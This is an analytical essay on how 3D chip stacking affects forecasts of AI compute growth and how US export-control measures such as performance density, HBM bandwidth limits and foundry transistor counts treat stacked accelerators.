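Operations on shorter numbers need less circuitry, so a chip can perform more of them per second. Total processing performance (TPP) removes this effect by multiplying operations per second by their bit length. Rubin's TPP is about 9 times the H100's. Chip designers can't keep gaining speed from shorter numbers for much longer, since two more halvings would take them from 4 bits to 1.

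The power figure is a rough comparison between the H100, at 0.86 W/mm² (700 watts over a die of about 814 mm²), and Rubin, at 1.34 W/mm² or more. The last row covers smaller transistors, better circuits and the move of input/output functions to separate dies. Together these amount to about 1.3-fold a year, close to the 1.34-fold a year measured for supercomputers.

Smaller transistors will contribute much less than that. TSMC promises 25 to 30 percent less power from the step to A14. One such step every three years would raise performance per watt by 10 to 13 percent a year. To stay on the old trend, designers would need about 20 percent a year from other sources, and stacking is one candidate.

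Nvidia and Huawei can also keep adding silicon without stacking it. Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend accelerators in each of the next two generations, but Epoch AI expects its manufacturing process to become only about 20 percent denser in that time. Most of the planned fourfold gain would have to come from larger dies and more dies per package. TSMC's largest packages will grow about 1.6-fold a year between 2026 and 2028. While packages grow this fast, few designers have to stack logic just to fit more into a package.

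### The forecast of a GPU plateau

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* that GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress.

The model assumes that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nm, a limit they reach in about 2030. Designers can then add cores for a few more years by using fewer transistors in each. The median date for this to end is 2033, with performance between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second.

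Hobbhahn and Besiroglu wrote that they did not account for 3D designs. In their model, a second full layer could at most double the number of cores and therefore the ceiling, which is a small change compared with the tenfold width of their range. They also cited Veedrac's estimate that transistor density could still improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether 3D integration succeeds. By that estimate, stacking would increase density by up to a factor of five, but only if wiring and power overheads were low.

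Performance at 32 bits has since become a less useful measure. Epoch AI lists AMD's MI325X, from 2024, at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations per second, already within the range for the plateau. Nvidia's H200, which has one die, reaches 0.67 × 10¹⁴, and its Blackwell Ultra, which has two large dies, reaches only 0.8 × 10¹⁴. Between these two Nvidia chips, 32-bit performance per die fell by about 40 percent while performance at the lower precisions that AI uses rose sharply, so a plateau at 32 bits would be of little use in forecasting AI.

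### Stacking as an obstacle in the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, their combined performance divided by that of one H100. Romeo Dean expected the total to grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. This rate combines a 1.35-fold yearly increase from more efficient chips with a 1.65-fold yearly increase from making more of them, and the two multiply.

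In this forecast, 3D packaging slows growth. Dean assumed that packaging capacity would double every year, then divided by 1.2 because new methods such as 3D packaging are harder to manufacture. He made the same adjustment for HBM because its stacks are getting taller. Without the two adjustments, production would double each year and total compute would grow 2.7-fold.

Stacking can't raise the efficiency term just by adding layers, because Dean defines efficiency as performance per square millimetre of die, and a chip with two layers has twice the performance and twice the die area. A forecaster who measured performance per square millimetre of footprint but multiplied it by total die area would count the second layer twice.

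Dean took the 1.35-fold annual rate from Epoch AI's historical trend. Epoch AI's current figure is 36 percent a year for 16-bit performance per chip, which includes gains from larger chips. Dean applied the rate to performance per unit of area, although he checked it against the designs he expected from Nvidia. Epoch AI has separately put growth in raw operations per second at about 20 percent a year, excluding gains from lower precision and from tensor cores, which are circuits built for the matrix arithmetic in AI. Performance grows 20-fold in a decade at 35 percent a year but only sixfold at 20 percent, so the choice of growth rate affects the forecast far more than whether a chip has one layer or two.

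The forecast has held up fairly well so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports more than 15 million in January 2026. He expected worldwide production of 25 million in 2026, which now looks too low because Epoch AI estimates 23 million for Nvidia alone.

### Newer forecasts

Dean expects a shortage of wafers to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, describes a similar slowdown based on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. In this forecast, growth in compute falls from 3.4-fold in the past to 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines. The world's AI data centres would still grow from about 30 gigawatts at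 the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts by 2031.

The published forecast has no separate term for stacking. Bonding two finished dies doesn't save EUV exposures, because each die made on an advanced process needs its own. Stacking also doesn't add gigawatts of power, and could only raise the number of operations each gigawatt supports.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates past growth instead of modelling supply. If the trends continue, the leading system of June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and use 9 GW. That is 4.5 kW per chip, about three times the figure for xAI's Colossus in early 2025. If a package held ten large logic dies, as TSMC's 2028 design could, each die's share would be only 0.45 kW. The forecast therefore doesn't require stacked logic, but it assumes that performance per watt keeps improving. Stacking might contribute to that improvement, so adding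 a separate gain from stacking to the trend could count it twice.

Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei and Nvidia discusses stacking when comparing transistor densities, but its production estimates up to 2028 depend mainly on HBM supply. In another analysis, Epoch AI argues that projects take about a year longer with each tenfold increase in scale, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. Stacking would change how much that cluster could compute, but not the time needed to finance and build it.

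### Twenty layers in ten years

If progress in transistors and design stopped and layers alone had to supply growth of 1.35-fold a year, a chip would need 1.35^t layers after t years. The number of layers would double every ln 2/ln 1.35 = 2.3 years and reach 1.35¹⁰ = 20 in a decade.

If energy per operation stayed the same, power per unit of footprint would rise just as fast. An accelerator at 1.25 W/mm² today would reach 25 W/mm², about eight times the 3.2 W/mm² of heat that TSMC removed from its test package. To stay at 1.25 W/mm², designers would have to cut energy per operation 20-fold, and that cut alone would provide all the growth in performance per watt.

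Better transistors would help, but not enough to run twenty layers at full speed. If energy per operation fell 30 percent every three years, it would reach about 30 percent of its starting value in a decade, and the twenty layers would still produce 7.6 W/mm². If cooling allowed 3.2 W/mm², operations per unit of footprint could rise about eightfold in the decade, or 24 percent a year. Nearly half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, would come from the single step to TSMC's new cooling and from using the cooling margin that today's chips leave unused. Repeating that gain would require an even better cooler.

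The chip would also need 20 logic dies for every one it has now. If a foundry had to increase its wafer output 20-fold to make the same number of stacked chips, it could usually provide the same arithmetic capacity by making 20 times as many flat chips.

### Why more layers don't mean more arithmetic per wafer

Suppose wafer supply limits a foundry to one million working logic dies a year, each performing one unit of arithmetic per second. A flat accelerator uses two dies side by side, while a stacked one uses four dies in two stacks of two.

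| Design | Accelerators | Arithmetic per accelerator | Total arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 500,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked, every stack works | 250,000 | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked, 90 percent of stacks work | 225,000 | 4 | 900,000 |
| The same, with the clock at 79 percent to limit heat | 225,000 | 3.2 | 711,000 |

Stacking doubles performance per accelerator, but total arithmetic stays the same at best. In the third row, each remaining die has to do 11 percent more useful work to make up for the failed stacks. Dean assumes that training runs use 40 percent of a chip's peak arithmetic, so stacking would have to raise that share to about 44 percent, or to 56 percent in the last row.

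The result changes if the lower die comes from an older process with spare capacity. WikiChip Fuse estimates that SRAM would cover nearly 30 percent of a typical large chip on N3. Moving all of it to a cheaper die underneath would leave room for up to 1.4 times as much arithmetic on each N3 wafer (1/0.7). That would increase total compute when the newest wafers are scarce, but designers can make this gain only once. They can also get part of this gain without stacking, as Nvidia did by putting Rubin's input/output circuits on separate dies.

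Stacking DRAM on logic doesn't require a second logic wafer, so the losses in the table mostly don't apply. But it still requires DRAM, and according to Epoch AI, Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB for its Rubin Ultra accelerator because memory is scarce and expensive. Bonding the memory to the processor would give more bandwidth per gigabyte, but it wouldn't increase the supply of DRAM.

### Inference gains more than total operations

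A forecast in operations per second misses most of the benefit of faster memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that measure, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The growth factor for useful capacity was thus almost 1.8 times what the usual measure suggests, even before any leading accelerator had DRAM on top of its main processor.

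The more of a company's computing is inference, the more stacked memory would add to its total output. Dean projects that in 2027 a leading AI company will use about 20 percent of its compute to serve customers, 20 percent to generate training data and 5 to 10 percent to run AI researchers, which would make nearly half of its computing inference. If a task takes up a share f of computing time and becomes s times as fast, the same hardware can do 1/(1 − f + f/s) times as much work in total.

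DeepStack's simulations gave speedups of 1.30 to 1.48 for decode with large batches, which would raise total output by 13 to 19 percent if f is one half. The best result for a single request, a speedup of 2.79, would raise it by 47 percent. These estimates are somewhat high because they treat all inference as decode and compare stacked chips with the older H200.

### Communication in large systems

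Large systems may benefit from more computing power in each package. In Nvidia's Blackwell racks, each of the 72 accelerators can send 900 GB/s to the others in the rack, but only 100 GB/s to accelerators outside it. If every package had twice the computing power and memory, a model that now needs 144 accelerators would fit in one rack, and the traffic that now crosses the slower network between racks would stay inside it.

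That benefit also requires faster links. Folding logic doesn't provide them, because the links, like the connections to HBM, leave through the edge of the die.

Epoch AI describes a "latency wall" in training, where every step takes a minimum time because data must pass through the whole model and back. A developer can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain batch size this makes training less efficient. Stacks shorten some signal paths by millimetres, which saves very little time compared with the delays between racks. They help more if they let the developer spread the model over fewer packages, so that messages make fewer hops.

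### When electricity is the limit

A 1 GW data centre can perform at most 1 GW divided by the energy per operation each second, so stacking dies raises that limit only if it lowers the energy per operation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2025 and increased its computing capacity about fourfold, so better efficiency contributed a factor of about 1.3.

Stacked memory could add a similar one-time gain. Reading memory at 22 TB/s takes about 530 watts at 3 pJ per bit and about 120 watts at 0.7 pJ per bit. If an accelerator uses 2,000 watts in total, the lower figure cuts its power use by about 20 percent, so the same electricity supports 1.25 times as much decode. Training would gain less because it moves less data per operation.

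Folded logic offers a saving of about the same size. Setting aside the effect of lower voltage, Huawei's processor core used about 12 percent less energy, which would allow 1.14 times as many operations per watt. Some of the voltage cut also came from shorter wires, so folding may save more than that. But Huawei measured the saving in a phone chip, and only part of an accelerator's power goes to logic.

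According to Epoch AI, Nvidia advertises 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt for Rubin as for Blackwell. That gain is far above the long-term trend and presumably reflects favourable workloads. Forecasters should expect equally flattering figures for the first stacked accelerators.

### One-time gain or trend

Compute grows so fast that a one-time doubling soon matters less. The table converts one-time gains into years of ordinary progress at 35 percent a year. It also shows how long each gain could make up for a shortfall of 20 percent a year, roughly the shortfall in performance per watt if only transistors keep improving.

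| One-time gain | Years of progress at 35% a year | Years it could fill a 20% gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 times | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 times | 3.7 | 6.0 |

Optimists reply that the old trend was also a series of one-time gains. Tensor cores, 8-bit arithmetic, 4-bit arithmetic and the second large die only look like a smooth curve when taken together. On this view, stacking also offers several gains, and engineers have three ways to continue it.

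Finer pitch is the most predictable improvement. TSMC plans to increase the density of its connections 1.8-fold in roughly three years, or about 20 percent a year. Finer pitch can also save energy. The power saving in Huawei's folded signal processor nearly doubled in the silicon for 2027, which has a finer pitch. But the benefit levels off. In folding, this happens once the bonds match the pitch of the wires. In DRAM stacked on logic, it happens because of controllers and heat.

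Layers beyond the second are less promising for logic. A third layer adds 50 percent to the transistors in a footprint and a fourth adds 33 percent, while each one adds heat. Huawei expects to use three or more active layers eventually, but hasn't said when. Extra layers are more promising for memory because they run cooler, although DeepStack's usable bandwidth peaked at about nine layers.

New architectures have the most potential. In the design study by Srimani and colleagues, redesigning a chip around monolithic 3D gained far more than folding an existing one. But the gain came mainly from adding parallel computing units, and a company with thousands of accelerators already has many such units.

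The optimists' case for stacking is strong for bandwidth, which could keep rising for two or three generations after memory moves on top of the processor. The case is much weaker for energy per operation, and it fails for arithmetic per wafer.

### What a forecaster should change

The right correction depends on what the forecast measures.

- **Total operations per second, estimated from wafers or die area:** add nothing for stacking. If the forecast counts accelerators instead, raise the performance of each stacked one and lower the number of accelerators by about the same factor.
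- **Operations per second where power is the limit:** raise performance per watt by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, once, spread over about five years from 2028. This adds 2 to 5 percentage points to annual growth while it lasts. A forecast that already extends the trend of 1.34-fold a year needs no addition, but stacking could justify keeping it on that trend for 4 to 11 months longer.
- **Inference capacity:** raise the decode speed of new accelerators by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 for large batches, and by 2 to 3 for services that answer few users at once very quickly. These gains should arrive around 2030. For a company that spends half its compute on inference, the first range raises total output by about 13 to 20 percent once its whole fleet has stacked memory.

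These ranges are judgements based mostly on simulations and phone chips. Forecasting a permanently higher growth rate would require stronger evidence, such as two successive generations of stacked accelerators that each cut energy per operation by a similar percentage without a new transistor process.

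## Do export limits based on die area still work for stacked chips?

One of the US limits on which AI chips companies may sell to China is based on a chip's speed divided by its die area. Like forecasters who divide performance by area, the officials who set this limit have to decide whether a second layer counts as additional area. Stacking can make the limit tighter or looser, depending on how they measure the area.

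### How the US classifies an AI chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, lists AI chips under entry 3A090 of its control list. It set the first limits in October 2022. A year later, it rewrote the entry around total processing performance (TPP) and performance density because some chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

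TPP is a chip's trillions of operations per second, counted across all of its processing units, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the full definition, which requires the exporter to use the theoretical peak speed at whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

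Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area", which is the total area, in square millimetres, of all logic dies made with a process that uses non-planar transistors. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat strip at the surface of the silicon. In a non-planar one, it flows through a raised fin or a set of thin sheets, so the transistor can shut the current off more completely. Most manufacturers moved to fins at the 16 or 14 nm node, so the definition leaves out dies from older processes.

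| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Both categories require a licence for China, but category b is much less restrictive because exporters can use an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. They tell the bureau about the sale and wait 25 days to see whether it objects. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both categories if their TPP is below 4,800.

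These thresholds date from 2023, and the bureau has since built on them. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China uses the same definition of TPP. In May 2026 it issued guidance on companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. According to the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), this guidance covers category a chips and the products that contain them.

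### Why the limit involves area

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid. A designer could split an 800 mm² chip with a TPP of 4,800 into three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, and a buyer could install all three to get the same arithmetic capacity. A limit on density, which is TPP divided by die area, prevents this. Each smaller chip covers 267 mm², so its density is still 6.0 and it stays in category a.

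The density limit applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If an H100 were cut into ten chips, each would have a TPP of 1,583, so none would fall under the entry, even though their density would be about 19. Few buyers would want to replace a large chip this way, because ten small chips need ten packages and have to exchange data over slower links.

### How the bureau counts stacked layers

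The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) says in its published answers to exporters' questions that when logic is stacked on logic, exporters have to add up the area of every level. They leave out HBM because it is memory, and they leave out dies with planar transistors. *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that the whole area of a logic die counts, including any SRAM on it.

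The table applies these rules to a chip that has a TPP of 4,000 on one 600 mm² die with non-planar transistors. Each added layer is also 600 mm².

| Layer added | TPP | Applicable die area | Density under the rule | Density by footprint | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 600 mm² | 6.7 | 6.7 | a |
| Non-planar logic die for cache and input/output | 4,000 | 1,200 mm² | 3.3 | 6.7 | b |
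| Non-planar logic die with as much arithmetic as the original | 8,000 | 1,200 mm² | 6.7 | 13.3 | a |
| Planar logic die for input/output | 4,000 | 600 mm² | 6.7 | 6.7 | a |
| DRAM | 4,000 | 600 mm² | 6.7 | 6.7 | a |

Adding up the area of every layer gives a stack of two arithmetic dies the same total as two dies side by side. That makes sense, because both use the same amount of silicon and do as much arithmetic. Such a chip is also over the limit on total processing performance (TPP), so its performance density doesn't matter.

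The weak point of these limits is that a chipmaker can add a layer that does no arithmetic. This layer can make the chip faster in practice, yet it halves the chip's performance density and moves it to a less restricted category. It is also cheap. Graening and colleagues estimate that 12 nm silicon, which normally has non-planar transistors, costs 0.056 dollars per mm², so 600 mm² costs about 34 dollars before bonding and failures.

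Adding die area can take slower chips out of 3A090. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 500 mm² has a density of 4.0, which puts it in category b. If a second 500 mm² layer is added and the TPP stays the same, the density falls to 2.0 and the exporter no longer needs a licence under 3A090. A chip with a TPP just below 4,800 would need about 3,000 mm² of logic to fall outside the entry.

Designers could also add area by placing an extra die beside the original one, but a layer underneath is more attractive because it takes up no extra room in the package and can do useful work. Either way, the added area can change the classification only of slow chips, because any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in category a whatever its density. The 2022 H100 has more than three times that TPP.

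One less clear case is a lower die that contains only SRAM, like the cache dies AMD adds to its desktop processors. Morgan Lewis's summary covers SRAM that can't be separated from a logic die, and the bureau excludes HBM because it is memory, but a separate SRAM die fits neither description. Whether its area counts could decide a chip's category, and the bureau asked companies to send it specific examples.

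Monolithic 3D raises a similar question about how to count area. The bureau's answer refers to "3D packaging of logic on logic", which describes joining finished dies, but a chip with two transistor layers built on one wafer is a single die. If such a chip had a TPP of 2,000 on 400 mm², counting its area once would give a density of 5.0 and put it in category b, while counting both layers would give 2.5 and leave it outside the entry.

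Planar dies cause the opposite problem, because arithmetic units on a planar layer add to TPP while the layer's area doesn't count, which raises the density. A chip made entirely with planar transistors has an applicable die area of zero, so its density is undefined. Presumably only the 4,800 TPP limit can apply to it.

### A fast chip with little arithmetic

Stacked DRAM changes neither TPP nor applicable die area, however much it speeds up the chip. For example, the test chip that Li, Xue and colleagues used to check their ATLAS simulator performs 253 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an 800 mm² logic die. Its TPP is therefore 4,048 and its performance density is 5.1, which puts it in category b.

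The stacked design was faster at decode in the simulations, but it would face a weaker export control than Nvidia's H200, which has about four times the total processing performance (TPP) and is in category a.

A designer could go further and remove half of the arithmetic units. The TPP would fall to 2,024 and the density to 2.5, so the chip would need no licence under 3A090, but it would keep its 16 TB/s of memory bandwidth. With 16-bit weights, each request needs one operation for every byte of weights the chip reads. The reduced chip could perform about eight operations per byte, so it could serve up to about eight requests at once before arithmetic slowed it down. Larger batches, prefill and training would be slower than on the full chip.

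This chip comes from a team in China, so it would not be exported there, but a US company could design a similar one. The first such products will probably be chips for edge devices, which are exempt from the density test if their TPP is below 4,800.

### The limit on memory sold separately

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added a third category, 3A090.c, for HBM. It covers memory with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre of its package or stack. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded this threshold. An HBM4 stack, at 2,048 GB/s, would need an area of more than 1,000 mm² to fall below it.

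For memory stacks, the bureau measures area by the footprint and ignores the number of layers. It limits bandwidth per area rather than total bandwidth because a chip designer could otherwise use more, smaller stacks to stay under the limit at little extra cost. A density measure helps with logic chips for the same reason.

The category also covers DRAM that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard, so it can include DRAM-on-logic, which has no standard. The four DRAM dies in Li, Xue and colleagues' chip deliver 16 TB/s from an 800 mm² footprint, or 20 GB/s per mm². That is ten times the limit of 2 GB/s per mm², so a company that sold such a stack to a Chinese chip designer for bonding would need a licence.

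The limit no longer applies once a manufacturer bonds the memory to a processor. The bureau excludes packages that contain both memory and logic if their main function is processing, and judges them by TPP and performance density instead. It reasoned that the controls on the finished chip would be enough. Those controls cover an H100, whose TPP is far above the TPP threshold, but not a chip with low arithmetic performance and high memory bandwidth.

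Memory with a simple control die underneath remains in category c. But if designers keep moving processor functions into that die, its main function will eventually become processing. A stack with a TPP of 1,500 and a bandwidth of 2 TB/s could then fall outside all three categories, because its TPP is below 1,600. Ten such stacks would have nearly the arithmetic capacity of an H200 and about four times its bandwidth, if the buyer could connect them well.

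### Transistor counts for foundries

A foundry often doesn't know what its customer will do with a chip. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Until then, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors, but some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the limits in US export rule 3A090.

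The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which the bureau issued in January 2025 and corrected in February, reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies now have to assume that any logic chip from a 16/14 nm or newer process, or with non-planar transistors, is a category a chip for data centres. They can overcome this assumption in three ways:

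- The chip's designer is on a list that the bureau has approved, or has temporary authorisation, and provides the TPP and performance density.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on the bureau's approved list confirms the same.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

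The foundry estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of the manufacturing process by the area of each advanced logic die and adding up the results, so every stacked layer counts in full. Epoch AI gives a density of 224 million transistors per mm² for TSMC's N3P process. At that density, 30 billion transistors take up 134 mm², whether they are in one layer or in two layers of 67 mm². Adding a cache layer can lower a chip's performance density, but it also raises the transistor count, so the extra silicon doesn't help the chip pass this test.

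The packaging conditions are just as useful for stacks, because a customer could otherwise order dies that each stay below 30 billion transistors and have another company stack them later. The foundry has to treat each die as a chip in category a unless it or an approved packaging company can confirm the final transistor count.

Bonded DRAM doesn't add to the count because it isn't logic. It would probably count as HBM under the definition in category c, in which case the package couldn't use the higher limits from 2027 onwards. None of this applies when an approved designer provides the figures. Nvidia, AMD and Apple are approved designers, so the foundry relies on TPP and performance density for their chips.

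### The 2026 limits for sales to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would deny any licence for an AI chip going to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

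Under the policy's strict conditions, a US laboratory without ties to the companies involved has to check the chip's specifications. The exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers, and can send China at most half as much of a product as it has sold for use in the United States. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so the presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped to China from other countries.

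Unlike the older measures, this bandwidth limit clearly covers memory bonded to logic. It includes all bandwidth between the chip and its DRAM, wherever the DRAM is and however the chip reaches it. The one exception is remote memory whose traffic already counts as "interconnect bandwidth", which the rule doesn't limit. Bonded DRAM doesn't qualify for this exception, because interconnect bandwidth excludes connections within a package. Li, Xue and colleagues' chip, with 16 TB/s, would be far over the limit.

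However, the limit applies only to chips that need a licence, so it doesn't cover the version with half the arithmetic, which is outside 3A090. The rule also counts only DRAM bandwidth. A processor bonded to a large SRAM, RRAM or flash layer could have much more bandwidth without its counted total approaching 6,500 GB/s.

The bureau's summary of the rule limits case-by-case review to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. The detailed conditions don't repeat that requirement, but if the bureau enforces it, stacked accelerators released later won't qualify for that review.

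| Measure | How it treats stacked layers | Does it cover DRAM bonded to logic? |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | Adds up the arithmetic of all layers | No |
| Performance density | Adds up the area of non-planar logic layers | No |
| HBM bandwidth per area | Uses the footprint | Only before bonding |
| Transistor count for foundries | Adds up advanced logic layers | Only by ruling out the higher limits |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | Adds up all connections to DRAM | Yes, if the chip needs a licence |

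### Controls on the tools for stacking

Limits on finished chips don't affect what Huawei can design and SMIC can make. To restrict that, the United States relies on controlling manufacturing equipment and HBM. Epoch AI has listed the main steps in stacking chips and checked which of the tools used in them are subject to export controls.

| Step | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for TSVs | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Partly: Lam's tools are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
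| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic, Plasma-Therm | No |
| Holding and aligning thin wafers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Wafer-to-wafer bonding | EV Group | No |
| Die-to-wafer bonding | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Inspecting bonds for alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

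The tools that polish wafers before bonding are also uncontrolled. Epoch AI concludes that Chinese companies can buy what they need for two layers, while the controls affect the harder tasks of improving yield and adding a third layer. The claim about yield is doubtful because yield depends heavily on inspection tools, which the table lists as uncontrolled. Two-layer chips also need TSVs, and the existing controls on TSV tools did not prevent Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro.

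The US also restricts equipment for factories that make advanced DRAM. Its January 2025 definition covers DRAM with more than 0.20 gigabits per mm², a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 µm², or more than 3,000 TSVs per die. A stack's density is the total capacity of its layers divided by its footprint, so a memory maker can't avoid the definition by stacking older dies. Two layers of 0.12 gigabits per mm² each, for example, count as 0.24 and exceed the limit. The TSV limit suits current HBM better than future designs, because a single DRAM die can connect to logic through millions of copper pads with few TSVs.

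### Should the US control bonding tools?

Bonding tools are a good target for export controls because stacking is one of the few ways Chinese manufacturers can still increase density without EUV lithography, and only a few companies make the most precise tools. Acting early would also matter. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million HBM stacks before the US restricted them in December 2024, and they may now be stockpiling bonders too. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch toolmaker, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. This is weak evidence of stockpiling because Besi also makes other tools, but its orders for hybrid bonders more than doubled in early 2026.

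The US would find it hard to enforce a ban on hybrid bonding tools alone, because some of the toolmakers are European, including Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria. The US claims authority over some foreign tools that contain chips made with US technology, but it has largely exempted exports from countries that can impose similar controls themselves. Chinese companies are also developing replacements. Naura presented a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and a ban would guarantee it customers. A ban would also affect many uses that have little to do with AI, such as flash memory, which the Chinese company YMTC already makes with hybrid bonding.

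If Huawei used the tools only for LogicFolding, the effect on its AI chips would also be small for several years, because its first folded Ascend isn't due until 2030 and folding adds no arithmetic per wafer.

The case for export controls is stronger for chips that stack DRAM on logic. Li, Xue and colleagues' chip has four times the memory bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and its logic die needs only a 7 nm process, which SMIC has. Bonding could let China get far more bandwidth from the DRAM wafers it has, though it wouldn't give China more wafers.

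The US could try to spare ordinary products by controlling only tools that bond at a fine pitch. By Huawei's rule, folding needs a pitch of about 2 µm or less, so a limit at that level would affect LogicFolding. It would do little to restrict DRAM on logic, which already gets enough connections at 6 µm. To restrict both, the US would have to control tools that Chinese makers of other products also use, and persuade the Netherlands and Austria to do the same. Without their cooperation, a ban would mainly move sales from US companies to their competitors.

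### What could replace the area measure?

The simplest change would be to divide TPP by footprint. Adding a cache layer would then no longer lower a chip's performance density, and the chip in the first example would stay in category a. But a stack of two arithmetic dies would also have twice the density of the same dies side by side, although both give the buyer about the same computing power. The bureau could instead count only the area of dies that contribute to TPP. Designers might respond by putting a few arithmetic units on the extra die, so the rule would also need to set a minimum contribution.

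Transistor count is useful because a foundry can estimate it without trusting the customer, and because it rises with every logic layer. But it would be too crude as a general export limit, since it can't distinguish an AI processor from a laptop processor and ignores memory bandwidth. The bureau has also had to plan increases to its transistor limit because ordinary chips keep gaining transistors.

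Measured performance comes closest to what the controls are meant to limit. The bureau could have a laboratory run a standard AI model on each chip and count the tokens per second, which would capture the benefit of stacked memory directly. But the result depends heavily on software. Epoch AI cites measurements by SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one program and 9,228 with another, at the same speed for each user. An exporter could submit a chip with poor software and improve the software after the sale. Testing would also come too late for a foundry, which needs to know whether it may make a chip before the chip exists.

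A limit on memory bandwidth would better close the gap that stacked DRAM creates. Bandwidth is a fixed property of the hardware, designers know it in advance, and the bureau has already written a definition that includes bonded memory. If total DRAM bandwidth separately triggered a licence requirement under 3A090, removing arithmetic units would no longer exempt a chip. The bureau could extend the definition to SRAM and flash in other layers, but it would have to set that limit carefully because ordinary processors also have very fast SRAM caches.

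A bandwidth limit can't replace TPP, because training and prefill depend mostly on arithmetic. It would also need a rule against splitting one fast chip into several slower ones, perhaps based on bandwidth per unit of footprint, as the HBM limit is. Each addition makes the controls harder to follow. One company complained to the bureau that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rules. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculations in 2023.

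Any fixed limit will also become outdated. The limit of 6,500 GB/s is above the bandwidth of the H200 but less than a third of the 22 TB/s that Nvidia's Rubin gets from ordinary HBM. As stacked memory spreads to less powerful chips, the bureau would have to either raise the limit or require licences for products that are no longer near the frontier.
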